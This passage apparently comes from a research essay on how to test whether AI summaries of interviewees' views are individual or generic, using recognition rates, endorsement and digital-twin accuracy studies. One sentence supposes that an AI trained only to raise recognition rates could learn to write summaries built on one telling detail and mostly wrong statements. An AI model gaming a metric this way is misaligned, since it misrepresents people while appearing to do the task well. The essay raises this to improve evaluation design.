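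A researcher could apply the same regression to summaries. A reader who has seen only the summary fills in a questionnaire as they think the person it describes did. The researcher then compares the reader's answers with the group's averages and with how that person's answers differ from those averages. A generic summary would produce a high *β*₁ and a *β*₂ near zero. The person described doesn't have to recognise anything, so this check also works for people who don't know themselves well.

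### The more individual summary can get less agreement

Suppose an AI writes ten statements about each person, and 95% of people would accept each statement. Average agreement with these generic summaries is 95%. But if participants have to choose between their own summary and a stranger's, both fit equally well, so they guess and the recognition rate is 50%.

Another AI writes a more specific summary. Seven of its statements are of the same general kind and also appear in the stranger's summary. The other three are specific, and each fits its owner with probability 0.8. The stranger's three specific statements each fit the participant with probability 0.5. Average agreement with the participant's own summary is

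(7 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.8)/10 = 90.5%.

The seven shared statements can't affect the choice. The participant picks the summary in which more of the specific statements fit, and guesses if the numbers are equal. The table gives the probability of each number of fitting specific statements.

| Specific statements that fit | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own summary | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.512 |
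| Stranger's summary | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The participant's own summary has a greater number of fitting statements 65.2% of the time, and the two summaries tie 24.5% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the recognition rate is 0.652 + ½ × 0.245, or about 77%. The summary with less agreement is the more individual one.

A company that compared the two AIs by endorsement would wrongly choose the one that writes generic summaries. It would make the same mistake if it showed people both summaries of themselves and asked which fitted better. If seven statements are the same in both summaries, and the generic summary's other three each fit with probability 0.95, people would pick the generic summary over the specific one about 68% of the time. Participants in Merrens and Richards's study showed the same kind of preference. To find which AI writes more individual summaries, the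 company has to test each AI's summary of a person against that AI's summaries of other people.

Some evidence suggests that people face this trade-off when they judge one another. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, Biesanz and Human (2010) told some participants to form the most accurate impressions they could of people in videos, and gave others no such instruction. According to Borkenau and Leising, the participants told to be accurate formed impressions that agreed more with what was distinctive in those people's self-descriptions but were less like the average person. An AI told to be specific may likewise write summaries that are more individual but get fewer yeses.

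### What digital twins add to an average answer

Tests of digital twins, AI models that imitate particular people, show that a twin can score high on accuracy and still lack individuality. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the 19 studies mentioned earlier in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Then 1,784 people and their twins answered new questions, which produced 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

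Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across people between the two sets of answers. This shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

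| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random choice, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748 with personal data and 0.734 without it. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and the 500 answers did not make the model significantly more accurate than demographics did. The correlations show a clearer gain, though 0.197 is still low. The model without personal data has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. On average, the twins' answers were closer to that model's answers than to the person's own.

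The two measures can disagree because accuracy ignores the direction of the errors. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who answer 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second captures the difference between the two people.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared AI twins with a much simpler prediction, the average of the other participants' answers to each question. This average was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair because the twins never saw the other participants' answers, but it shows that a prediction can score well on accuracy without using any information about the individual. Of the 52 empirical papers in its review that applied twins' predictions, only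 six compared them with individuals' answers across several questions, and none of the six used this baseline.

The twins contained some individual information. After removing each question's average, Ahn and colleagues found that the predictions in Peng's data accounted for 4.4% of the variation in people's answers. When they reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.04%.

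Some of the remaining variation is noise that nobody could predict. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the averages was stable, and the rest changed between the two occasions. Opinions on specific questions accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 stable percentage points, and a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people accounted for the other 6.4. The AI recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. A summary that calls the radiographer "cautious about AI" may therefore be correct and still miss most of what is individual about her, such as who she thinks should pay for tests.

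Averages over everyone also hide which people a model describes badly. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models answer a personality questionnaire as particular people, based on their Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better with people near the middle of each trait than with people at the ends, whom they often scored close to the middle. Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, gave GPT-4o people's demographics and personality scores. The model approximated some average patterns across 91 psychological measures but reproduced the differences between individuals only modestly.

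These experiments used models that are now out of date, and predicting new answers is harder than summarising old ones. Peng and colleagues also found that a summary about a tenth as long as the 500 answers worked about as well as the answers themselves. So the results don't show that AI summaries of interviews are generic, though they do show that average accuracy is a poor way to test whether they are.

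### From correlations to recognition rates

A rough calculation shows what these correlations would mean in a recognition task. Suppose that a participant sees a record of their own answers to *k* questions and a record of a random stranger's, and picks the one closer to their present views. "Closer" here means a smaller sum of squared differences. Let *r* be the correlation between people's records and their present views. If the answers follow normal curves and are unrelated across questions, the recognition rate is

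*F*ₖ(*r* · √(*k*/((1 − *r*)(3 + *r*)))),

where *F*ₖ is the cumulative *t* distribution with *k* degrees of freedom, which statistical software provides.

For a twin with an *r* of 0.2, ten questions give a rate of about 65%. For people's own answers from four weeks earlier, *r* is about 0.61 and the rate is about 93%. With four questions, the rate falls to 82%, even though the record is a perfect copy of what the person said. A 50-word summary has room for about four positions, so a researcher shouldn't expect everyone to recognise even a faultless one a month later. The limit could be higher for opinions that people have discussed at length, because many questions in this dataset were about economic choices and other matters that people may never have thought about.

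### When a high rate is misleading

A high recognition rate can come from a single distinctive detail. Suppose a summary of a radiographer's views contains one statement that only she would have made and nine others that each have an even chance of being right about her. If the distinctive statement settles her choice, she will always recognise the summary, even though almost half of its statements are wrong on average.

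| Summary | Average agreement | Recognition rate with two options |
|---|---|---|
| Ten generic statements | 95% | 50% |
| Seven generic and three specific statements | 90.5% | 77% |
| One telling detail and nine unreliable statements | 55% | 100% |

The last summary has the highest recognition rate, but it would be the worst one to use when representing her in a discussion. An AI trained only to raise recognition rates could learn to write such summaries.

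A participant can also choose correctly because the other options were worse. Suppose that each of the ten statements in a participant's own summary fits with probability 0.4, while each statement in a stranger's summary fits with probability 0.2. The participant will pick their own summary about 84% of the time, more often than in the example with three good specific statements, even though on average six of the ten statements in their own summary are wrong.

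A summary with a high recognition rate can also leave out important views. If nearly everyone in a group wants outside tests for AI models, a statement about these tests won't help anyone find their own summary. A writer who wanted the highest possible recognition rate would leave it out and use the space for unusual opinions. The radiographer's summary would then be easy to recognise, but a reader would learn her opinion about small companies without learning that she wants tests at all.

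### When a low rate is misleading

A vague summary is only one possible cause of a low recognition rate. The other participants may hold similar views, or the person may not know their own views well enough to recognise them. The person may also have changed their mind since the interview.

A summary's recognition rate can depend heavily on how like-minded the stranger is, even when the summary and its average agreement stay the same. The summary with seven shared statements and three specific ones that fit with probability 0.8 had a recognition rate of 77% against a stranger whose specific statements fit the participant half the time. If the stranger mostly disagrees with the participant, and each of their specific statements fits with probability 0.2, the rate rises to 94%. With a like-minded stranger whose specific statements fit with probability 0.7, it falls to 60%, and at 0.8 it falls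 to 50%.

Recognition rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the distractors are comparable, even after conversion to d′. A company that reports 94% in a sample of the general public may have a worse AI than one that reports 60% among safety inspectors. To compare two AIs fairly, a researcher should have both summarise the same interviews, and for each participant use summaries of the same other people as distractors. Researchers should also publish the distractors, or at least report how closely the questionnaire answers of the people they describe matched those of the participants.

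Poor self-knowledge is harder to measure, as Carlson found when his volunteers failed to recognise their personality profiles. A researcher with more information can often narrow down why people fail to recognise their profiles.

| Possible cause of a low rate | What else the researcher would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The summary is vague | Strangers rate it about as highly as its owner does, and a model can't match it to the interview. |
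| The participants think alike | Their questionnaire answers are similar, and the rate rises with distractors from a more varied group. |
| People don't know their own views | They also fail to recognise summaries that a model matches easily and that they corrected themselves. |
| People have changed their minds | Their answers to the same questions differ from those they gave before the interview. |

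Several causes can be present at once. Someone with weak opinions may give vague answers, which lead to a vague summary, and may also answer differently a month later.

### Making the rate more informative

The simplest addition is the rating that participants give each summary after choosing. Owners' average rating shows whether the summary is good enough to use, and the gap between owners' and strangers' ratings of the same text shows how much of its appeal is specific to the owner. In the ten-statement example, a stranger would accept 81.5% of the more specific summary (7 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.5, divided by 10) and its owner would accept 90.5%, a gap of 9 points. The gap for the generic summary is zero. Acquiescence and flattery can still inflate ratings, but comparing owners with strangers removes much of this effect if both groups are equally inclined to agree.

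Choices about single statements show which parts of a summary are right. The radiographer might choose between "The state should pay the examiners" and "Companies should pay the examiners", then between equal and lighter tests for small companies. If the summary contains one telling detail and nine unreliable statements, participants will always choose the detail but pick each of the others only about half the time. Each pair should appear on a separate screen, because Carlson found that people's overall preference influenced their judgements of the sections.

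These choices also need a control group of strangers, because nearly anyone would choose "AI should be safe" over its opposite. For each statement, the researcher can subtract the share of strangers who choose it from the share of owners who do, which gives a simple measure of distinctive accuracy. However, splitting a summary into statements separates positions from the reasons that connect them. A person might accept every sentence and still object that the summary as a whole gets the emphasis wrong.

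Using both near-neighbour and random distractors is more informative than using either alone. With four options each, a rate of 80% against random people and 30% against neighbours suggests that the summaries capture people's general positions but few details. If both rates are close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, the summaries may not capture even those general positions.

Repeat testing can show whether some people always recognise their summary or everyone sometimes does. Suppose that 60% of participants choose correctly from four options. Everyone might have a 60% chance of being right, or 47% might always recognise their summary while the others guess. If everyone completes two rounds, 36% will be right both times in the first case and 50% in the second. The second round needs a new summary of the participant as well as new distractors, because otherwise the participant's own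 summary would be the only familiar text. The researcher can have the AI summarise a different half of the interview for each round.

Participants should also answer the short questionnaire again when they return. Comparing their two sets of answers shows how much their views have shifted, and so how high a recognition rate the researcher can reasonably expect.

### Statements of common ground

Some summaries are meant to fit many people. After interviewing 100 hospital staff, an AI might write that they want outside examiners to test medical AI before hospitals use it. If they share this view, nearly all of them should accept the summary, and none should be able to say that it describes them better than it describes their colleagues. A recognition rate near chance is therefore expected here, though it would be a fault if the AI had written a separate summary for each person.

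A statement of common ground needs typical accuracy, which Cronbach linked to studies in which people estimate a group's opinions. In Chowdhry and Newcomb's study, members predicted what share of their group would agree with various statements, and leaders did better than others. Cronbach warned that the leaders may only have had a better idea of the usual range of percentages, without knowing which statements were more popular. An AI that estimates support for policies should therefore also be tested on whether it can tell which policies are more popular. Ahn and colleagues similarly argue that the right test depends on the claim. A study of a population's average opinion needs accurate averages, whereas a model that stands in for a particular person has to capture how that person differs from the average.

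Endorsement is therefore a better test for common ground than for individual summaries, but it isn't enough, because nearly everyone would endorse a statement like "AI should be developed responsibly", which settles nothing. Participants should have to choose between the proposed statement and a serious rival, preferably one that makes the trade-offs clear, as in the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues. The hospital staff, for example, could choose between outside testing that delays new tools by six months and immediate access without testing.

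An average can also misrepresent a divided group. If half the staff want small companies to face the full test and half want them exempt, "a lighter test for small companies" matches the average opinion but may be nobody's view. Even if 95 of 100 people approve a summary, the five who object might be the only five who work at small clinics. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so an AI that drafts common ground from predicted opinions could overlook people outside those groups. The researcher should report approval separately for each group with a different stake in the decision.

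Recognition tasks can still be useful for testing summaries of a group's views. Hospital staff could choose between a statement drafted from their interviews and one drafted from interviews with AI developers. If they can't tell which is theirs, the AI may have missed what the staff care about, or the two groups may want the same thing, which would help anyone negotiating an agreement between them.
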